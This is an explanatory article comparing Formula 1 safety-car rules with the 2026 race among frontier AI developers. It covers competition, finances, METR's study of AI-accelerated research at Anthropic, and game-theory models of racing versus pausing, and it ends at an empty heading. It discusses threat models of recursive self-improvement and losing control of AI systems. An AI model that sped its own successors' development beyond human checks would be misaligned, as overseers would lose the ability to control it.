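# The race between frontier AI developers and the missing means of slowing it

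## What a caution flag does in motor racing and what AI development lacks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Google develops its Gemini models at Google DeepMind, a laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. All three are frontier developers, meaning that their best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. By late 2026 the heads of all three had publicly backed a slower pace or shared limits. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, while other forces still pushed for acceleration. No rule required any of them to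 slow down.

A slowdown could apply to a model's training, release or internal use. Training, in which a model learns from data, begins with pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities and is the slowest and most expensive part, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Release means opening the finished model to customers. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that companies earn back a significant part of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Internal use is the company's own use of a model, before release or without one, including for research on the next model. All three require compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent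 $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with only 27% going to paid use and much of the rest to training, research and free users. A company that postpones a release can therefore go on training, and one that postpones training can go on using its newest model in-house.

### The racing rules

Formula 1 has an established procedure for slowing every car at once. The 25 June 2026 issue of *Section B*, the sporting regulations of the sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), sets it out. A "caution flag", as it is commonly called, requires every driver to slow down and forbids overtaking. The FIA uses four signals of increasing severity for this purpose.

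A yellow flag applies to one stretch of track. Under the FIA's *Appendix H* (2026), marshal posts should be no more than 500 metres apart so that marshals can observe the whole circuit. Marshals warn drivers of danger and report incidents to race control immediately. A single waved yellow flag means a driver must slow down and be ready to change direction. The stewards, who judge breaches, expect to see earlier braking or a noticeable drop in speed. Two waved flags mean the driver must slow significantly, be ready to stop, and clearly abandon any attempt at a meaningful lap time. In qualifying, officials delete the lap. Drivers may not overtake from the point where the flag applies, but racing continues on the rest of the circuit.

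The virtual safety car slows the whole field without putting a vehicle on the track. It is used when part of the track needs double yellow flags and people may be in danger, but the danger does not warrant a real safety car. The Race Director, who is in charge of running the race, orders it. Every team receives a message, and light panels around the circuit show "VSC". A standard electronic control unit then sets a minimum time for each sector between two panels. Drivers must go slowly enough to be above that time at least once in every sector, at two fixed lines, and again when the panels turn green. With a few exceptions, nobody may overtake. Once the Race Director judges the track safe, teams receive a second message. Between 10 and 15 seconds later, the panels turn green and drivers can race again immediately.

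When people on or near the track are in immediate physical danger, the Race Director can send out the safety car. All marshal posts wave yellow flags, and the safety car joins the track wherever the leader is. Drivers must keep to minimum sector times while they catch up with it, then queue behind it with gaps of no more than ten car lengths, or twenty in poor visibility. Before the restart, the Race Director may order lapped cars to overtake and rejoin the back of the queue. The safety car then switches off its orange lights to tell drivers that it will leave at the end of the lap, and the leader sets the pace from there. Once the safety car has turned off into the pits, each driver may overtake again after crossing the line.

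A red flag suspends the race. Overtaking stops, the pit exit closes, and all cars drive slowly into the pit lane and line up. Teams may do only listed jobs, such as changing tyres and repairing genuine accident damage. Officials set the restart order from the last point at which they could determine every car's position, and give at least ten minutes' warning before the race resumes. The cars leave the pits, do one or more laps behind the safety car and restart either from the grid or on the move. If the race cannot resume, officials take the result from the end of the second-to-last lap before the one in which the red flag was shown.

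If a driver goes faster than the minimum time allows under either kind of safety car, the stewards can impose a five-second or ten-second penalty, a compulsory drive through the pit lane, or a ten-second stop there. If they impose the penalty after the finish, a drive-through becomes 20 seconds and a stop becomes 30 seconds. Teams cannot appeal against these penalties. For more serious offences, the stewards can disqualify a driver or suspend them from the next event.

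Under a virtual safety car, every driver slows in place, so a leader who was 20 seconds ahead is still roughly 20 seconds ahead when racing resumes. Behind a real safety car, the same lead shrinks to a few car lengths. At the Abu Dhabi race that ended the 2021 season, a restart for the final lap left Lewis Hamilton on old tyres against Max Verstappen on fresh ones and decided the championship. Part of the dispute afterwards was over whether "any" lapped cars meant all of them, and the FIA reworded the rule, as AutoIndustriya's *FIA tweaks safety car rules after Abu Dhabi finale incident* reports. Anyone designing a slowdown for AI faces the same choice between preserving the gaps and closing them, and the leading company has good reason to care which is chosen.

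### Siegler's comparison, and three words to keep apart

Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, and OpenAI had just paused some development, when the technology columnist M.G. Siegler published *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* on 19 August 2026. Siegler (2026) wrote that the race had begun to look like "a caution flag situation", with drivers slowing behind a safety car so that no one gets killed. In the FIA's terms he was describing the safety car, since a yellow flag alone slows drivers on one stretch only. He added that the analogy was imperfect, first because no formal agreement to pause or slow down existed. He saw ad hoc caution instead, with some structures in preparation: a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal from Hassabis for a standards body to test them.

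Siegler also wrote that cynics would say the laboratories wanted to shut out competitors, wanted to rein in spending before selling shares to the public, or had run out of compute. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives from caution. Under the FIA's rules, drivers may overtake a car that slows with an obvious problem, even behind the safety car. Similarly, competitors can overtake a company that slows for its own reasons, whatever they are.

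In August, OpenAI called what it was doing "pacing", although part of it was a pause. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training, testing or releasing a model. Pacing means continuing to develop AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), shows why it helps to name the activity being paused. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These positions are consistent because he
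had paused one training run in order to pace the rest of the company's development work.

A waiting period is narrower than either. For a fixed time, a developer may not use a new model to develop its successors. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, in the full form without human involvement. Racing rules offer no precedent, because a Formula 1 car does not help design the next one. Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. Work on safety and security is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

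### Five working parts

The FIA's procedure depends on five parts working together: a trigger, an authority, a limit that applies to everyone, a way to check compliance backed by penalties, and a restart.

Race officials slow the cars when people are in danger, and their response depends on how immediate the danger is. In December 2026, there was no event or measurement that all frontier AI developers accepted as a reason to slow down. Amodei had proposed capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which training or deployment would halt unless safety had improved to match. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI had proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

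The Race Director can order a caution without any driver's consent. No one had comparable authority over AI developers, and the accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

Anthropic's delay was a unilateral slowdown, so it bound none of the company's rivals. A coordinated slowdown, in which several companies or countries slow down under a common rule, remained a proposal. Anthropic also decided for itself what work could continue during the delay. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research was still running and would make up for some of the lost time. In Formula 1, by contrast, the FIA decides what work teams may do on their cars under a red flag.

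Outside evaluators could check AI developers only by invitation. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like that of an employee. Neither arrangement carried a penalty for going too fast. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the filing gives outsiders no way to check the dates. Tech Trenches, which mentions the filing, slightly overstates the problem when it argues that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay at all because no outsider had seen the original November date.

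There was no common restart either. Anthropic alone would judge whether its security and safety work was good enough for it to begin in January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if it was not. He does not think voluntary steps like this are enough, and argues that only a law would secure wide compliance.

### Where the comparison fails

Even with the missing parts, AI development would differ from a Formula 1 race because it has no agreed finish. A Grand Prix has a set distance and ends with a chequered flag, and the FIA's rules cover what happens if the safety car is still out on the last lap. Siegler names several things the AI companies might be racing towards: artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people at most intellectual work), recursive self-improvement, the best staff, the best models, or just the best test scores. How much a company would lose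 by slowing depends on which of these it believes it is racing towards. If the first to reach self-improvement gains a permanent lead, six weeks could decide the outcome. Microsoft and Amazon, whose chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, would lose much less.

The sport also has a single organiser. The FIA writes the rules, appoints the Race Director and most of the stewards, and licenses them. AI companies answer to different governments, and no body can exclude all of them from the contest.

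AI development also has no closed list of entrants. A Formula 1 grid in 2026 has 22 cars, and nobody can join halfway through. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. He estimates that the best American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. New entrants don't need a licence from the others. Amazon, for example, recently introduced Ergo, a model with open weights, which others can download and run themselves. A pause that applied to only three companies would leave the rest free to overtake them.

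The hardest difference to repair is that a dangerous ability or tendency inside an AI model, unlike a wrecked car, may not show until someone tests for it or something goes wrong. Amodei says keeping control depends partly on being able to look inside a model and see what it is actually doing. In racing, marshals clear the track while the drivers circulate, and everyone can see when the road is clear. AI companies must do much of the equivalent work themselves. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees in early December, with no agreed test of when they will have finished.

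## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete

How much a company risks by slowing down depends on how close its rivals are, and at the frontier they are very close. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the leaders with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

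OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest in that period, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Some of those changes may be measurement error. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, according to ProPakistani. The margin of error is usually wider than one point. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of about 145 to 149. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

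The lead has changed at least twice more since June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, held the record at 169 until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. Fable 5.2 may not have kept the lead for long, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. In early December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest model at the frontier, but he thought it had become less useful in many ways and still did most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

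Rankings also vary with the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. But Carbon was ahead on an office automation benchmark in Anthropic's own results.

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong draws a different lesson from the same index. He argues that if the best model's lead over other models really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages are shaky because they depend on where Epoch AI chose to set its scale. Still, if a lead is small and brief, a company gains less from being first than the word "race" suggests, and it can slow down less without losing its place.

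### Four months of releases

In August, the frontier seemed "sort of paused" to Siegler, who thought Google had fallen behind again. United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026) that Google had shelved its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro. By the end of November, all three companies had released new flagships. The November dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took them from the companies' announcements.

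| Date in 2026 | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Early September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
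| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 soon after Astra came out, although Amodei had just asked the industry to slow the release of new capabilities.

### How a lead becomes money, and money the next lead

A better model brings in customers and revenue. That revenue, and the prospect of more, attracts investors, whose money pays for the compute and staff that produce the next model. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus gives figures for most of these steps.

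Anthropic's customers mostly pay based on usage. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Many large customers have no long-term contract, so they can move their spending when a rival releases something better.

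Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but growth slowed to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', though he notes that some blame a summer lull. OpenAI, by contrast, told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra, with revenue running at $50 billion a year and heading for $70 billion by the end of December, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Both accounts fit the idea that customers follow the best model, but OpenAI was raising money at the time and had also cut its prices.

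The companies also compete for those customers on price. In late September Anthropic cut the running cost of Opus 5.5 by 40%. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded within about an hour with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at roughly half the price of their predecessors. In November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below Fable 5.1, and OpenAI then matched that price with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google offered Carbon at half price until the end of the month. A company that stops releasing models while its rivals do this is left selling an older product at a price they have already undercut.

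Investors now provide very large sums. In Anthropic's November listing, they bought about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million of those shares and its seven founders sold more than 23 million. A group of technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Excluding the founders' shares, Anthropic raised about $105 billion before fees. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

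The new shareholders have little say in how fast Anthropic develops AI. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares, but they don't have enough votes to block it.

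Compute made up most of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, at $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that the company spent about $5 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was far larger, at $104 billion, but this mostly reflects an accounting charge for notes that investors could exchange for shares, which rose in value as the company did.

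Anthropic's future commitments are larger still, at about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the roughly $68 billion that a full year of sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in. Under its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. From December it also expects to owe about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the rival Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If Anthropic postpones training, it still owes this money, though it can use the spare chips to serve customers. It also had $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September, before the listing. The commitments put more pressure on it to keep growing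 over several years than to avoid a delay of a few weeks.

The companies also spend money on staff. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and that its Nasdaq listing should make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. Shares that people can sell make it easier to recruit from rivals, and they give employees a personal stake in the company's growth.

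Some of these figures are more reliable than others. American securities rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not usually the accounts for part of a year. An auditor should therefore have checked Anthropic's results for 2024 and 2025, but may not have checked those for 2026. OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, declined to comment on the figures attributed to it.

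The competitors also have financial ties to one another. Google sells compute to Anthropic, owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price and took part in the private share sale, so it profits when its rival does well. Microsoft and Amazon are big investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their chief executives say they can let others lead, a position that Siegler notes is easier to take because of these investments. Both companies want to direct their customers to whichever model suits a task best, and both are still building their own models. Their restraint does little to slow the leaders, because their money and data centres help produce the leaders' next models.

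### When the best model helps to build the next one

A newer feedback loop runs inside the companies and does not depend on sales. A developer's best model helps its researchers write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work on its successor, which speeds up development again. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Since a company can use a model this way without releasing it, public rankings may not show the lead that matters most.

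Anthropic tells investors much the same. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making this loop the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. The company also warns that using AI to speed up research may improve its models faster than it can develop matching safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

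The best outside evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's training data, compute and test scores and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That amounts to about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, which mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them.

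Employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where those using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for chips or for an experiment to finish.

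Even the more careful estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos.

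Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic did not believe it had met this threshold, but by early November it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

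METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison, and that its measure covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Across the industry, Epoch AI's index rose in a roughly straight line from September 2024 to September 2026. Fable 5.2 then scored above that line, but Bogaart and colleagues describe this as "just one data point". The evidence supports a rough doubling at one company over one year, but not yet a sustained doubling across the field.

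In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined work under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the longer tasks that its AI agents completed still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI made its measurements itself, and METR's findings cover only Anthropic, so they neither confirm nor contradict any of this.

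### Shorter tests and later reports

Companies test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and usually publish the results in a document called a system card or model card. Both take time that a rival can use. In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

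Reports came late or not at all in the same period. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The o3 case is stronger evidence about competition because insiders named competition as the cause. In the other two cases, outsiders can see that the reports were late or missing but have to guess why. Google did better in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon with what Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, called a "robust safety report".

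Competition also limited what METR could tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His safety argument is reasonable, since publishing the methods could speed up every developer. But withholding them also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers of the redacted report can't tell how much each reason counted.

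### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make AI safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company that shows a safety practice is workable puts pressure on its rivals to adopt it, because they want the same staff, customers and press coverage. In his latest essay, Amodei writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

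He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes a tension, since leading gives a company more influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. One is to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the other is towards better safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices, Anthropic's included, "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the bargain is a poor one. He also points to Amodei's admission that this way of influencing rivals still works, though less powerfully, for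 a company that is not in front, which weakens the case for leading. A smaller worry is that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and so mislead the other companies about what matters to applicants.

There is some evidence that rivals copy a leading company's safety practices, as Amodei argues. OpenAI accepted a form of embedded evaluators after Anthropic committed to them in September. But that took weeks, while OpenAI followed Anthropic on price in about an hour. Amodei does not deny that commercial competition works against this copying. He and Mowshowitz differ mainly on how much safety the leading company can offer. Getting every developer to copy careful work at the frontier could be worth some acceleration if such work is enough to make powerful AI safe. Otherwise, it leads all of them to build systems they cannot control sooner than they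 would have.

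## Why a company that slows alone achieves little

When one company postpones a training run, its rivals can match the delay or use it to overtake. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which the rivals will do and how much the delay reduces the danger. The models simplify a great deal, but their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can trace each result to the assumption behind it.

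### When restraint is stable

Suppose two equally capable companies are heading for superintelligence, and each must either race or pause until development is as safe as possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models this choice for states, but its formulas work just as well for companies. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, a catastrophe that harms both companies by C on the same scale. The pause is temporary, so if both companies pause, each still has an even chance of winning later. A company that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 68%, if uncertainty about the technology is moderate. Each company's expected payoff is then as follows.

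| What the two companies do | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races while its rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

When C is 0.5, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.53 rather than 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.35 rather than 0.27 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.35, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither company would gain by changing its choice alone.

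When C is 1.5, a company that races against a pausing rival gets only 0.42, so it has no reason to break a mutual pause. But mutual racing is also stable, because a company that pauses alone gets 0.17 instead of 0.20. Each company wants to pause only if it expects the other to, which makes this a problem of trust. When C is 3, pausing pays better whatever the rival does. The structure of the companies' incentives changes when C is about 0.76 and again when it is about 2.2.

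Both thresholds fall if the loser keeps some of the value of a win. If it keeps 30%, they drop to about 0.23 and 1.2. Second place at the frontier is probably worth something, given how often the lead changes, so restraint should be easier to sustain than the table suggests. Roussel and colleagues also find that when one company is well ahead, sometimes only the leader pauses. It will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the company behind races for its small chance of overtaking.

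Nobody can measure C. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its own value, so its C is close to zero and it races. Executives who also count their own lives, or other people's, have a higher C. The 15% is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base partly on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control.

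### An early model, and the danger of knowing too much

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

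In this model, only the winner's precautions matter. If a careful team adds precautions until it loses, it gives up the prize, and the world gets whatever level of safety the winning rival chose.

How much safety the teams choose depends partly on their enmity and on what they know about capabilities. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

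A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Public knowledge is generally more dangerous than private knowledge, but it can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. More competitors usually increase the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five.

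The finding also depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck by adding a "decisiveness" setting, which controls how much a performance lead improves the chance of winning. Public information then leads competitors to relax if they turn out to be far apart and to cut corners if they turn out to be close. The corner-cutting effect dominates only in highly decisive races. In the paper's plotted case, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous kind at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65% chance of winning.

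Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example in which ignorance encouraged a race. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so it built its own quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers chose such examples to illustrate their model, so the examples do not test it.

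By this reasoning, news of a close rival would be more dangerous in a race to recursive self-improvement, where a small lead might be decisive, than in a race to top a benchmark index.

### When rivals can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, whereas real companies can watch one another and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

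There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. If either firm's does, both face a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

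Suppose both firms stand exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both pace, developing at speed g, they stay safe and their profits grow at g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, that future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate. Racing is worth

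1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

If r is 0.30, α − β is 0.20 and g is 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10), or 5. With a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.67, so both firms do better by racing. If the hazard rises to 0.15, racing is worth 1/0.25, or 4, and both do better by pacing.

A higher joint payoff is not enough for an equilibrium, which also requires that neither firm gain by deviating. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

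- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), mutual racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from the threshold can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it won't accept less.
- If the hazard lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows, a leader gains from a short spell of safety.

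In the example, the lower cutoff is 0.10, where the two payoffs are also equal. The upper cutoff is half of α, so the difference between α and β no longer determines the outcome by itself. If α is 0.40 and β is 0.20, the upper cutoff is 0.20, and at a hazard of 0.15 the firms could end up either pacing or racing. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.05, the upper cutoff is 0.125, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at that hazard. A high β, meaning that a rival's progress hurts a firm badly, widens the range in which firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. Anthropic's β is probably high, since many of its large customers can easily switch.

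In that middle range, slowing can succeed or fail depending on how the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers, in which the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold. One firm is at the threshold with a small lead and slows to the safe pace while its rival races to catch up. If the rival then slows too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a short safe interval but loses its lead. In that case, slowing until the rival draws level and then racing again is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. Slowing is therefore the wrong choice, though only by 1.5%.

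In the peaceful outcome, the leader lets its rival catch up before both settle at the safe speed. The slowdown also has to start early enough. If capability is already far beyond the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because a pause would mean a long wait without growth. Even during a pause, the existing models would remain dangerous until safety research caught up.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff in the first example falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Pacing is then worth 7.14, compared with 6.67 for racing at a hazard of 0.05. The hard part in practice is knowing where the threshold lies. Both firms in the model can see it, but real developers have no agreed measure of how much capability current safety work can support.

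### Hidden progress

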